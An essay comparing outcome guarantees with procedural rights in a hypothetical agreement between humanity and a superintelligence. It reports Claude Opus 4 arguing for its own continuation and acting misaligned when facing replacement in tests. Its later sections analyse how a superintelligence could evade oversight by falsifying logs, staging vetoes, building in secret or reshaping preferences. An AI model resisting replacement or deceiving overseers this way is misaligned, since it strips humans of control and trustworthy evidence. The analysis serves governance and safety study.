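# Procedural Rights and Outcome Guarantees in Agreements Between Humans and a Superintelligence

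## Two kinds of promise: results and procedures

A superintelligence is an AI, or a group of AIs acting together, that is far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task. None exists today. If one emerged with aims of its own, people might try to reach an agreement with it on what each side may do, what each must leave alone, and how to settle matters that affect both.

Parties to an ordinary agreement have some way to enforce it. A tenant whose landlord breaks the lease can go to court, and a state whose neighbour breaks a treaty can impose sanctions or, at the extreme, fight. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay of June 2026, describes superintelligent systems as able to overpower the national security institutions of whole countries. People dispute that prediction, but the topic is distinctive because it assumes humanity would hold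 a promise from a party that no court or army could compel. Whether such a party would have its own reasons to keep the promise is a separate problem from what the promise should contain.

Nobody has made an agreement between humans and a superintelligence, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from formal models of bargaining, political philosophy, the law and history of dealings between unequal parties, and research on present AI systems. These sources carry different weight, since a theorem holds wherever its assumptions do, while an old treaty between an empire and a weaker neighbour is at best an analogy.

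The treaties that people now propose would instead bind states to one another, with the aim of stopping anyone from building a superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published one such draft in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the United States and China would join first, and no signatory could train an AI with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. By 2025 about thirty models had already been trained with more than ten times that many. The draft does not include a superintelligence as a party.

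Governments are far from signing anything so strict. At a summit in Barbados in late 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to "begin discussions" on a common framework for managing AI risks, as dpa-AFX reported in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He hoped to have the framework by the following year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

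### Outcome terms and procedural terms

An outcome term is a promise of a state of affairs, such as survival, territory or a quantity of resources. The party making the promise may bring that state about however it likes. A procedural term is a promise about how decisions will be made, whatever is decided. A hospital that guaranteed a patient's full recovery would be offering an outcome term. If it promised only that no surgeon would operate without her consent, it would be offering a procedural term, and it would have kept its promise even if she consented and then died during surgery.

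Four procedural rights matter most for an agreement with a superintelligence. A veto is the power to stop a proposed or ongoing action by objecting to it. A consent requirement prevents an action from beginning until named people have agreed. A right of exit allows people to leave an arrangement or a jurisdiction with enough resources to live outside it. A standing say is a permanent share in decisions about a shared domain, short of a veto over all of them. A shared domain, such as near-Earth space, is something both parties use or affect and neither can make decisions about without affecting the other.

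Vetoes and consent requirements are easy to confuse because either can stop a project, but if nobody responds, a project subject to a veto goes ahead and one that requires consent does not. MIRI's draft treaty contains both. The treaty's technical body may update most definitions, and an update stands unless the Executive Council, where the leading states sit, vetoes it. The head of that body may also change key thresholds in an emergency, but such a change lasts at most thirty days unless the Council approves it. If the Council never meets, the ordinary update stands and the emergency change lapses. The difference would be greater between a superintelligence and humanity, because a party that thinks and builds much faster than people could present them with more proposals than they could read, and under a veto all the unread ones would go ahead.

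Exit works differently because the person who leaves changes nothing for those who stay. A right of exit also requires more than permission, since the person leaving must take along enough to live on. Someone leaving the Earth, for example, needs air, fuel and a place to land. MIRI's draft treaty lets a state withdraw on twelve months' notice, and during those months the other parties may make sure that it does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. That is sensible in arms control, but it is close to the opposite of a right of exit in this sense.

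| Right | Who must act | What silence from people means |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | People, by objecting | The action goes ahead |
| Consent requirement | The superintelligence, by asking and then waiting | The action may not begin |
| Right of exit | The person who wants to go; the superintelligence must then let them leave with the means to live | They remain under the arrangement |
| Standing say | Both sides, each time a decision comes up | The decision may go ahead without their view, but they keep their seat |

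### An example agreement

We will test each right against the same illustrative agreement, given below. Nobody has proposed this agreement, and a real one would be far longer.

Outcome clauses:

- Humanity survives.
- Humans keep the surface of the Earth.
- Humans receive a fixed supply of energy.

Procedural clauses:

- Humans may veto any works that would alter the Earth's climate or sky.
- No term of the agreement changes without human consent.
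- Any person may leave, with the means to live elsewhere.
- A joint council of humans and the superintelligence decides on near-Earth space and communications.

Suppose the superintelligence plans a belt of solar collectors in orbit, large enough to appear as a bright band across the night sky. The outcome clauses would allow it, because people would still be alive, on their land, with their energy. The council would have to consider the plan because the belt would occupy near-Earth space. Because the belt would also alter the sky, people could veto it even after the council had approved it. If the superintelligence later wanted to halve the energy supply, it would have to ask, and if no one replied, the supply would stay the same. Someone who hated the belt could leave, even if other people had let it pass.

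The clauses do not specify who speaks for humanity. "Humans may veto" could mean a veto by a world assembly, by referendum or by any single person, and these would be very different vetoes. The clauses also leave out some questions that might matter to people, such as what happens on Mars, and the superintelligence would decide those alone.

### Obligations of result and of conduct

International law has an older distinction between kinds of promises, which resembles the division into outcomes and procedures but is not the same. A state breaches an obligation of result if the required result does not come about. It breaches an obligation of conduct only if it fails to use all the means at its disposal to bring the result about. The International Court of Justice used this distinction in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change.

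In the opinion, the Court identified a procedural duty of result and a substantive duty of conduct in the same paragraph of the Paris Agreement. That paragraph requires each state to prepare, communicate and maintain a national climate plan. The Court called this duty procedural and an obligation of result, so a state that submits no plan is in breach, however hard it tried. The paragraph also requires states to pursue domestic measures with the aim of meeting their plans. The Court called that duty substantive but held it to be one of conduct, so a state that makes its best efforts and misses its target has not violated it. The Court added that some duties have features of both kinds, and that neither kind is automatically more onerous.

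A drafter writing terms for a superintelligence would therefore have two choices to make for each clause. Variations on the example agreement fill all four boxes:

| | Obligation of result | Obligation of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| About a state of affairs | The fixed energy supply arrives | The superintelligence uses every means it has to keep the supply running |
| About how to decide | An objection halts the works | The superintelligence does its best to consult the council before acting |

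The promises in the right-hand column are riskier with a superintelligence than with a state, because someone has to judge whether the efforts were good enough. In the Court's view, that standard depends on factors such as a state's level of development and its circumstances, which outsiders can estimate. By the same logic, a superintelligence would owe an enormous amount of effort, but only it would know what it could have done. The example agreement avoids this problem by stating its outcome clauses as results. If the energy does not arrive, the superintelligence has broken the term, whatever its explanation. This wording has an obvious weakness in the survival clause, since no humans would be left to enforce it after a breach.

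Procedural duties of result also have a weakness, because a party can satisfy them through formal compliance, which means following every step of a procedure after it has stopped influencing decisions. The Court addressed a version of this problem in the climate case, where it rejected some states' argument that the content of their plans was theirs to define. It held that adopting a policy "as a mere formality" does not discharge the duty, that each plan must go further than the one before, and that it must reflect the state's highest possible ambition. The judges could assess the content of the plans because the Paris Agreement has a goal, which they took to be limiting warming to 1.5°C, and they could judge whether a plan was able to contribute adequately to it. A council that shares out radio frequencies between humans and a superintelligence may have no such goal to measure its decisions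 against.

### Rawls on fair procedures and fair results

The American philosopher John Rawls asked in *A Theory of Justice* when a fair result can be defined apart from the procedure that produces it. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, sets out the three cases he distinguished:

- **Perfect procedural justice:** there is an independent standard for a fair result, and a procedure that guarantees it. Two people divide a cake by letting one cut and the other choose.
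- **Imperfect procedural justice:** there is an independent standard, but no procedure always meets it. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and sometimes fails.
- **Pure procedural justice:** there is no independent standard, and a result is fair because it came from a fair procedure. Whoever wins a properly run lottery has won fairly.

Cutting and choosing looks like an attractive model for a bargain with a much cleverer party because neither side has to trust the other's good will, but it depends on two conditions that a superintelligence could violate. First, the chooser must be able to judge the pieces. She gets at least half the cake by her own estimate, but a cutter who knows far more than she does about what is inside could leave her content with the worse piece. Second, the cutter must let her keep the piece she chooses.

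In the example agreement, survival has an independent standard, which is whether people are alive. Judged by that standard alone, the veto over climate works resembles a trial because it can produce the wrong result. People might allow a project that kills them or block one that would have saved them. If the veto's only purpose were to keep people alive, it would be just a tool, and a poor one wherever the superintelligence judged the dangers better than they did. The case for it would then have to rest on distrust of the superintelligence's judgement or intentions, or on the value of not living under its unchecked power, a condition philosophers call domination.

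The joint council is probably closer to the lottery. There might be no correct answer to how bright the night sky may be, or how many orbits each side should have, apart from what the two sides settle by a fair process. If so, an outcome term could not replace the council, because nobody could write down in advance what outcome to promise. Someone who thinks that there is always a best allocation, and that a superintelligence would find it, will reject this argument and see the council as another imperfect procedure, slower than asking the superintelligence for the answer.

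### Promises from a company to its models

In the nearest existing practice, humans make the commitments to AI, rather than the reverse. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) covers what happens when the company retires a Claude model. Safety was part of the motive, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 had argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and had turned to misaligned behaviour when the test left it no other option.

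Anthropic's commitments contain one promise of each kind. The outcome promise is that Anthropic will keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. This also covers models in significant internal use from the time of the commitments onward. The procedural promise is that when Anthropic deprecates a model, it will interview the model about its development, use and deployment, and record any preferences it has about future models. Anthropic does "not commit to taking action" on those preferences.

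So the interview gives the model a hearing, but none of the four rights in the table above. The model cannot stop its retirement by objecting, the company need not wait for its agreement, and the model has no way to leave and no seat in later decisions. In the Court's vocabulary, the interview is still an obligation of result, since the company either holds it or does not. The company could fully meet that obligation while ignoring every answer. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a page of documentation for developers, suggests that preserving the weights is the main promise, since it mentions preservation by name and leaves the interviews among the "other measures".

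Anthropic has done more than its written commitments require. In a pilot interview before its retirement, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then wrote a protocol and published a support page. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. It expressed a wish to keep sharing its reflections, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the resulting newsletter of weekly essays, planned to run for at least three months. Staff review each essay and post it by hand without editing it. They can veto an essay but say they will rarely do so. Anthropic also kept the model available to paying users, without promising to do the same for other models.

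These cases are modest tests of the procedure because the company did not have to choose between its plans and a model's objection in either one. Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement, and Opus 3 described itself as at peace with its own. After the Opus 3 interview, the company's policy was to act on models' preferences at least when the burden is small, but it still did not commit to acting on them in every case.

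## What a fully kept outcome guarantee can leave out

Even if the superintelligence keeps every outcome clause of the example agreement, so that humanity survives, people hold the surface of the Earth, and the promised energy arrives each year, two things could still be missing. First, the agreement leaves open the questions its clauses do not cover and does not specify who will decide them. Second, people would lack freedom in the sense that some political philosophers give the word, because they would keep their land and energy only for as long as the superintelligence chose to let them. The case for the first gap rests on economic models of contracts between firms and the case for the second on philosophical argument, and neither predicts what a superintelligence would do.

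### Residual control

A power station that buys coal from the mine next door can write the price and tonnage into a contract, but the contract cannot list everything that might happen to the mine over thirty years. When a shaft floods or someone invents a better furnace, somebody has to decide what to do. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) therefore divides contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover every other decision about the asset. Owning the asset means holding the residual rights. If the power station buys the mine, the power station's managers decide what to do about the flooded shaft.

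When one firm gains residual rights, the other loses them, and Grossman and Hart argued that this loss always distorts behaviour. For example, a mine's managers will put less work into improving the mine if a new owner can later take most of the benefit.

Control matters even when the two sides can bargain afterwards. Suppose a project that the example agreement does not mention is worth 10 to the superintelligence and would leave humans 6 worse off, in some common unit. In models in this tradition, the sides can usually renegotiate once the project comes up, and they split any gain equally. Let *h* be what humans would get if the talks failed, *s* what the superintelligence would get, and *T* the largest total the two can reach together. Humans then end up with *h* + ½(*T* − *h* − *s*). The residual right matters because its holder decides what happens if the talks fail, which fixes *h*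 and *s*.

| Project outside the agreement | If the superintelligence holds the residual right | If humans hold the residual right |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 10 to the superintelligence, costs humans 6 | It goes ahead, and humans lose 6 | It goes ahead, the superintelligence pays humans 8, and each side gains 2 |
| Worth 10 to the superintelligence, costs humans 14 | Humans pay 12 to prevent it | It does not go ahead, and nobody pays |

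The first project goes ahead whoever has control, because it creates more than it destroys. Control only determines who bears the loss. The second project destroys more than it creates, so it doesn't happen in either case, but if the superintelligence has control, people have to compensate it for not going ahead. This generously assumes that people own something worth 12 to the superintelligence, and that it would rather trade for that than take it. If they have nothing to offer, the harmful project goes ahead.

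The same distortion would arise in an agreement with a superintelligence. A city would hesitate to build a new observatory if only the outcome clauses protected the city, since the superintelligence could brighten the night sky the year after the observatory opened.

Courts enforce the residual rights of a firm that owns a mine. The example agreement does not assign residual rights to anyone, and no court could enforce them against a superintelligence, so in practice they would belong to whoever was able to act. Humans would not be able to act on Mars or inside a data centre that the superintelligence runs.

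Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this theory to AI. A designer who trains an AI by reinforcement learning writes a reward function, a rule that gives a value to each action in each situation. Like a contract, it is incomplete because the designer cannot think of every situation in advance. They mainly wanted to explain why human contracts work despite this. Law and culture supply terms that nobody wrote down. A cleaner whose only instruction is to empty the bins will not throw away a wallet that has fallen into one. The paper proposed research on AI that could connect an incomplete instruction to the norms around it, as the cleaner does.

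When an AI works for a human, the human's purposes settle what the terms missing from their agreement should be. A superintelligence that bargains as a separate party has its own purposes. It could understand exactly which missing term people would have wanted and still have no reason to supply it.

### Three matters that the example agreement leaves out

Suppose the superintelligence creates a billion new minds on Mars that are neither human nor parts of itself. No outcome clause applies to them. If the agreement contained only outcome clauses, the superintelligence might even count the new minds as part of humanity, and the survival clause would then protect them and perhaps nobody else. The procedural clauses help a little, because they give the joint council a say if the new minds need orbits around the Earth or a share of the communication channels. Letting the new minds share the human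 energy supply or fill human seats on the council would change the terms and so require human consent, but the superintelligence might claim that it was only interpreting the word "human" and didn't need consent.

A second project is mining the Moon. Mines covering the near side would destroy the face that people have always seen. The outcome clauses allow this, but people could stop it with their veto over works that alter the sky, although the drafters may have had only satellites in mind. The veto would not cover mines on the far side, which nobody can see from Earth, and the council would have authority over those mines only if the Moon counts as near-Earth space.

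The third matter is heredity. Suppose the superintelligence offers parents free changes to their children's genes, for better health and a calmer temper, and each family is free to refuse. After a few generations most people are calmer, and perhaps readier to accept whatever the superintelligence proposes. The guarantee has been kept, since people still have their lives, land and energy, but they never made a collective decision about the change. The right to leave would help families that objected. But the offer would also change the people who hold the veto and sit on the council, who could become easier to persuade even if the procedures stayed the same.

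| Matter | With outcome clauses only | With the example's procedural clauses as well |
|---|---|---|
| New minds on Mars | The superintelligence decides | The superintelligence decides, unless the minds need shared orbits, shared channels or a change of terms |
| Mines on the near side of the Moon | The superintelligence decides | Humans can stop them |
| Mines on the far side | The superintelligence decides | Unclear |
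| Changes to children's genes | The superintelligence makes the offer, and each family decides | The same, and families that object can leave |

The procedural clauses as drafted do not do very well, because they are also written topic by topic. The drafters could fix this with a referral clause that sends the joint council any matter that affects people and that no other clause covers. In economists' terms, residual control would then be joint, and the council would appear in every row of the table. No list of outcomes can do this, because each item names a result that someone thought of in advance.

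### "No human shall be worse off"

A defender of outcome terms might answer that the drafters should have written a broader clause. If the superintelligence promised that no human would ever be worse off, the promise would cover Mars, the Moon, children's genes and anything else that came up.

Whether someone is "worse off" depends on the comparison. If the comparison is with the day of signing, the superintelligence could keep every later improvement for itself. If it is with what would have happened otherwise, probably only the superintelligence could work that out. The clause also needs a way to weigh gains against losses. An astronomer who loses the dark sky might get cheaper energy and a longer life in return. If her loss counts on its own, each of eight billion people can in effect veto almost everything. If the gains can outweigh it, someone has to decide how much gain makes up for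 a given loss. The clause doesn't cover some cases at all. Parents who accept the genetic offer may conceive a different child from the one they would otherwise have had, and that child is not worse off than if she had never existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

Someone would therefore have to interpret the clause. If the superintelligence interprets it, the clause is effectively a promise to do what the superintelligence judges to be good for people. That promise might be very valuable, because a superintelligence that had learned to fill gaps as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hoped could know better than any court what people meant by "worse off", and could settle the many cases that resemble the wallet in the bin. But it could not find the intended answer where people intended nothing or disagreed. It would also be judging its own case, which human legal systems forbid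 even the ablest judges to do.

If a panel of humans interprets the broad clause instead, and can halt a project, then people have a veto. The clause would then close the gap, but only because the drafters had attached a procedure to it.

The defender can fairly reply that procedural clauses have gaps too. People may veto works that would alter the sky, but would a sky one per cent brighter count? Could the superintelligence divide its belt of solar collectors into ten thousand small projects, each too faint to notice? How long must it wait for an objection? The consent clause does not specify how many humans must agree, or what happens if half of them refuse.

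These gaps are easier to tolerate because the drafters of a procedural clause do not have to foresee the matter itself. They only have to specify who will decide it when it arises, and those people will know far more about it than the drafters did. A procedure can also settle disputes about what it covers. Many legal systems let a tribunal rule on whether a case falls within its authority, and the joint council could have the same power. The superintelligence could still dispute the clause that grants this power, and at some point only custom or force settles what the words mean.

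The drafters can at least choose whether contested works may proceed during a dispute. Unclear wording puts the superintelligence at a disadvantage if the works must wait, and puts humans at a disadvantage if the works may proceed. Waiting is not always safer, because an asteroid could hit while people are still arguing over whether the superintelligence may deflect it.

### Domination

Suppose the drafters do manage to write a clause for every possible question, and the superintelligence keeps them all. People would still be unfree according to Philip Pettit, the leading modern defender of the republican tradition in political thought. In his view, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in some of the other's choices, even if it never does. He gives the example of a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse is still not free, because the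 rider can pick up the reins.

Pettit calls interference arbitrary when the powerful party can interfere or not as it pleases, and nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected as they themselves understand them. He can therefore regard the laws of a good democracy as compatible with freedom, even though they interfere with people, because citizens can contest the laws and the government has to answer them.

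The rival view, called negative liberty, holds that a person is free if nobody actually prevents her from doing what she wants. By that standard, people living under a fully kept agreement could be very free. Much of the disagreement about domination depends on which of these two ideas a reader starts with.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applied Pettit's account to superintelligence. He started from a remark of 1970 by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if people were lucky the computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow asked whether it would help if the owners were kind. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, set out the argument in numbered steps before criticising it. In condensed form they are:

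1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Few people would deny the first step outright, and the second and third follow from Pettit's definitions. Sparrow spent most of his effort on the fourth, which he defended against three replies.

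Sparrow argued that a friendly AI that interfered only in people's interests would be a benevolent dictator, and that people who live well under a dictator do so only because the dictator allows it. He conceded more to the reply that a friendly AI would first ask people what they wanted and then carry it out. But being heard is only half of what republicans demand. A government's power is compatible with freedom, he wrote, when it is "hostage to reason", so that citizens who are not persuaded can check it and eventually overthrow it, whereas nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

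The last reply is that designers might build an AI that would never want to harm people. Sparrow thought that people would still not be free, because the AI could harm them if it did want to. Only an AI that was *unable* to act against humanity would leave them free. He doubted that designers could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that an AI with so little choice about its desires would count as a genuine agent. Fixing its desires permanently would also be dangerous, in case its idea of human interests were wrong.

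Sparrow also expected domination to change how people behave. They would try to please the superintelligence, as dogs try to please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react. He concluded that researchers should reconsider developing AI at all. He had no interest in better terms, although he allowed there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets.

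### Luck's reply

Luck tested Sparrow's argument by replacing the superintelligence with God, defined only as an agent at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as a friendly superintelligence. God's goodness would not prevent domination, because people would have no control over how God acted on it. God might consult them, but they could not remove God from power and could hardly meet God as equals. Every reason Sparrow gave for not wanting a friendly superintelligence is therefore also a reason for not wanting God to exist. Anyone who would welcome such a God, whether or not they believe in one, has to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

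Luck weakened Sparrow's point about agency. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody concludes that they are not agents. A superintelligence might likewise be unable to want certain things and still be an agent.

Luck rejected the first premise. He imagined a future in which a superintelligence cannot act against human interests. Its technologies make people rich, decadent and frightened, and they destroy or enslave every other civilisation in the galaxy to protect their luxury. In a second future the same things happen, except that the superintelligence can act against human interests and stops the attack. It dominates people, but Luck thought this future was clearly better. He concluded that people should want what he called optimal freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while some well-motivated power can still step in when that would be right.

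Luck used childhood to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, without claiming that adults are like children. The philosopher Anca Gheaus has argued that parents inevitably dominate their children, and that removing parents' power to do so would deprive children of things that matter more, such as proper care and closeness.

The parallel with God will not persuade readers who do not want God to exist, but the argument from the two futures does not depend on it. A republican might answer that people could avoid domination by agreeing beforehand to let the superintelligence stop them from attacking other civilisations, much as citizens consent to a police force. But they avoid domination only if they keep control of the arrangement, and the people in Luck's story would use that control to cancel it. This is hard for Pettit's side to answer, because a check offers little protection if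 the people it restrains can remove it after they have gone bad.

The story involves an atrocity against third parties, though, so it supports a narrower power than the one at issue. It gives no reason to let a superintelligence decide how bright the night sky should be. An agreement could allow a superintelligence to stop massacres while leaving people's own affairs to them. Luck's idea of optimal freedom also depends on the motives of the dominating party, which people would have no sure way to check. Luck himself was not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

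In a mid-2026 essay about handing decisions to AI, Forethought raises the related worry that AIs will lock in the moral beliefs of people alive in the twenty-first century. Forethought therefore argues for AIs that reflect on moral questions and act on their conclusions, even when these differ greatly from current practice. A permanent human veto could contribute to this lock-in if people used it to block every change they found strange.

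### A right that the superintelligence can withdraw

Procedural rights seem to be the natural remedy for domination. A definition by the philosophers Arnold and Harris, which Luck quoted, even makes procedures part of the concept: power is arbitrary in so far as no effective rules or procedures reliably constrain it and give the weaker party control over its use. A veto might or might not help humans survive, but having some right of that kind is part of what it means to be free in Pettit's sense.

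But the important words are "effective" and "reliably". Suppose people veto the belt of solar collectors and the work stops because the superintelligence chooses to respect the veto. It could choose differently the next day. People would then have the veto, like their land and energy, only for as long as the superintelligence allowed it. If the superintelligence can withdraw a procedural right whenever it likes, the right does not end domination. Sparrow's argument seems correct on this point, whatever one thinks of his conclusion.

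Human constitutions seem to pass the same test. An army could suspend any of them, but no one person can, because it takes the cooperation of many people who could refuse. *Against Against Handover*, an October 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, gives a plausible reason why democracies usually survive. A would-be tyrant needs workers to run the economy and soldiers to hold power, and enough of them believe in democratic rule to turn against him. A superintelligence would need nobody's cooperation, or, if it were a group of AIs acting together, only the group's.

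The answer would change if something outside the agreement prevented or deterred withdrawal. Designers might build a superintelligence that could not want to override a veto, which Luck's point about agency makes a little easier to imagine. Other AIs might punish it for breaking its word. In either case the outside constraint would provide most of the protection, but the procedural clause would make that constraint more useful. With a written veto, the other AIs could react the first time the superintelligence ignored an objection, whereas with only outcome clauses they might not react until people lost their land or their energy.

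Pettit also treats freedom as a matter of degree, so even a partial constraint on a superintelligence makes the people under its power somewhat freer. A superintelligence that would lose a little by breaking a public promise is slightly more constrained than one that has promised nothing. If it would lose nothing, the promise adds no constraint.

A revocable right can still be worth having. Imagine two worlds with equally powerful superintelligences and the same supplies of energy. In one, people argue about the belt and vote to stop it. In the other, the superintelligence decides, kindly and well, and people read about it afterwards. Under Pettit's definition, people in both worlds are dominated, and equally so if both superintelligences could do as they liked with impunity. Most people would probably still see a difference, because in the first world they are running some part of their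 own lives.

### Protected but without a say

The essay *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, November 2026) describes the second of those worlds and objects to it without using Pettit's vocabulary. Teslo recalls a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the large laboratories and who expected a benevolent AI to rule over a permanently disempowered humanity. He told her that he would prefer a different outcome, but that this one was much better than everyone dying. Teslo had recently moved to San Francisco and had found that many people there counted this among the better futures.

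Handover is the usual name for an arrangement in which humanity gives up control of its future to a godlike AI and people live on in comfort in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. Teslo distinguishes this from successionism, the view that it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity altogether. She objects to handover because she cannot see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also doubts that people would still find ways to be useful to one another. She does not claim that handover will happen, and notes that building a technology does not make someone good at predicting its effects on society.

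Teslo's evidence about what AI researchers think is anecdotal. But the example agreement without its procedural clauses would produce the future she describes, and most of her complaints would still apply even if the superintelligence kept every remaining clause forever.

The Astral Codex Ten essay makes the best case that good outcomes are enough. It treats the state as a service provider that supplies order, coordination and redistribution. If robots collected the rubbish better than people do, towns would use robots, and the essay applies the same reasoning to legislators and presidents. It describes an election in which one candidate is a perfectly aligned AI that is more honest and capable than its human rivals and closer to the reader's own opinions. It suggests that someone who still prefers a human may just want to see one of their own kind in power.

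The argument is strong against anyone whose only objection is that the ruler would not be human. It is weaker against Teslo, because its examples depend on procedural rights. The AI president has to win an election, and voters could presumably choose someone else next time. In another of the essay's proposals, each citizen can override her AI representative, which votes as she would if she were better informed. Even the comparison with rubbish collection assumes that a town can dismiss a bad contractor. The essay's boldest proposal lacks these protections. Teslo describes it as asking a fully aligned AI to arrange the world as it sees fit, and thinks it is the one Alexander favours.

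Astral Codex Ten's comparison with human rulers is a better argument. Once AI has replaced workers and soldiers, whoever commands the AI armies could take over and never lose power. Bertram (2026), in *Into the darkness?*, has a similar worry about governments that can monitor and manipulate nearly everyone. Humanity could survive AI, he fears, and still end in permanent tyranny, without the freedom and equality that modern political philosophy has treated as humanity's destination. If the realistic alternative to a benevolent superintelligence is a human dictator with the same machines, Sparrow's argument counts against both and gives no reason to prefer the dictator.

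People might also lose their say without anyone deciding to hand over control. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay giving its author's views rather than the company's, imagines firms whose AI systems do nearly everything better than people can. If human involvement only slows a firm down, its owners have a strong reason to step back, and competition pushes other firms to follow. The author thinks people might benefit tremendously from this and still lose their ability to shape events. Anyone who defends a human veto or a seat on a council has to address the same pressure, because these rights slow decisions and put the side that waits for people at a disadvantage.

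By the end of 2026, some AI company leaders had publicly rejected handover. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as writing that people should not accept it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting humans to surrender their free will to AI and said AI needs "legitimate democratic processes" to govern it. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* replied that a legitimate process would start by asking people whether they want the technology at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubted that the companies had any alternative to handover. Apart from not building superintelligence, he thought every alternative he knew of was either worse or too unstable to last. If he is right, an agreement full of procedural rights would be among the unstable arrangements.

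EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) also reports Teslo's argument that a permanent transfer of authority could prevent later generations from shaping their own choices, and that a permanent human veto could let people lock in their own mistakes. These risks are not quite symmetrical, because people who gave up the veto might have no way to get it back. People who kept it could still take a wise AI's moral advice whenever it persuaded them, although some generations might never be persuaded.

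Teslo also argues that people who surrendered oversight could not know whether the superintelligence would keep using its power in their interest. An outcome clause gives them little help, since it can appear secure until the day the superintelligence breaks it. If people occasionally use a veto, they can at least see whether the work stops.

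## How people could tell that a procedure is being honoured

Suppose people veto the belt of solar collectors, and construction stops. This is evidence that the superintelligence honours the veto only if a superintelligence that ignored vetoes would probably have kept building. It may already have found a better source of power and lost interest in the belt, in which case construction would have stopped without a veto.

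Suppose, for illustration, that people are dealing with one of two superintelligences and do not know which. The first always stops a project when they object. The second does as it likes, but happens to stop nine times out of ten. Each stopped project multiplies the odds that they are dealing with the first by 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and ten in a row multiply the odds by nearly 3. If a project continues despite an objection, they know they are dealing with the second. But if the second would also stop every project of the kind people have objected to so far, the multiplier is exactly 1, and even a million stopped projects of that kind would not help them tell which one they are dealing with.

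A much more capable party could deliberately bring the multiplier close to 1, because it would know what people were watching and they would not know its plans. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, lists private information among the conditions that can lead to deception and conflict.

### Three classes of trace

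People could see for themselves whether some procedures are being honoured. For others, they would have to rely on records that the superintelligence could falsify, and some violations would leave no trace.

After a veto, anyone with a small telescope could look for the belt and see that the orbit stays empty. After someone leaves the Earth, her friends could see that she has gone. People would still need some telescopes, and some way of comparing observations, that the superintelligence does not run, because otherwise it could fake what they see in the sky.

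Even then, people would see that the work had stopped without seeing why. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz (1963) imagined an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. The man halts because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries. He would have halted even if the sentry had been unarmed, so the sentry only appears to have power over him. A superintelligence could create a similar appearance of human power by proposing a project it did not want and letting people stop it.

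People have to rely on records for what they cannot observe. To check that mining on the far side of the Moon began only after they consented, they need to know when it began, and the only source might be the superintelligence's own log. The minutes of the joint council might show a long discussion of a decision that the superintelligence had made a month earlier. Asking it how it made the decision might not help either. Researchers found in 2025 and 2026 that the reasoning present-day models write out is an imperfect record of how they reach their answers.

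A record is better evidence when it has to agree with physical facts that are hard to change. The best historical evidence for this comes from nuclear inspections, in which a state declares its nuclear material and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the declaration. North Korea (the DPRK) made its first full declaration in 1992. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), the plutonium and waste it declared did not match the agency's analysis, which suggested that the country had more plutonium than it admitted. To lie successfully, North Korea would have needed false figures that were consistent with each other and with the chemistry, which a superintelligence could presumably produce.

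Violations that leave no trace happen before the procedure starts. The superintelligence might never submit a matter to the council, or it might shape people's preferences so that nobody wants to object. Bachrach and Baratz called this "nondecision-making", the practice of restricting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. They complained that researchers who looked for power only in the decisions people made would miss it.

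Suppose the superintelligence spends ten years making films in which bright night skies look beautiful, and then proposes the belt. It waits for objections, as the agreement requires, and receives none. People could compare opinion polls from before and after the films, or ask a community that had never watched them. They would find that opinion had moved, but this would not show whether the superintelligence had persuaded people or manipulated them, because some of the films might contain good reasons to change one's mind.

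### A right that nobody has used

People who have held a veto for fifty years without using it have no direct evidence that it works. It may still work, if the superintelligence anticipates their objections and proposes only what they will accept. Bachrach and Baratz describe a president who sends Congress only bills that most lawmakers are likely to accept. Congress passes every one, but this does not show that the president has power over Congress, and if anything he is deferring to it.

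But a superintelligence that submitted its popular projects and built the unpopular ones in secret would also go fifty years without an objection, so people could not use the lack of objections to tell it apart from the most respectful superintelligence.

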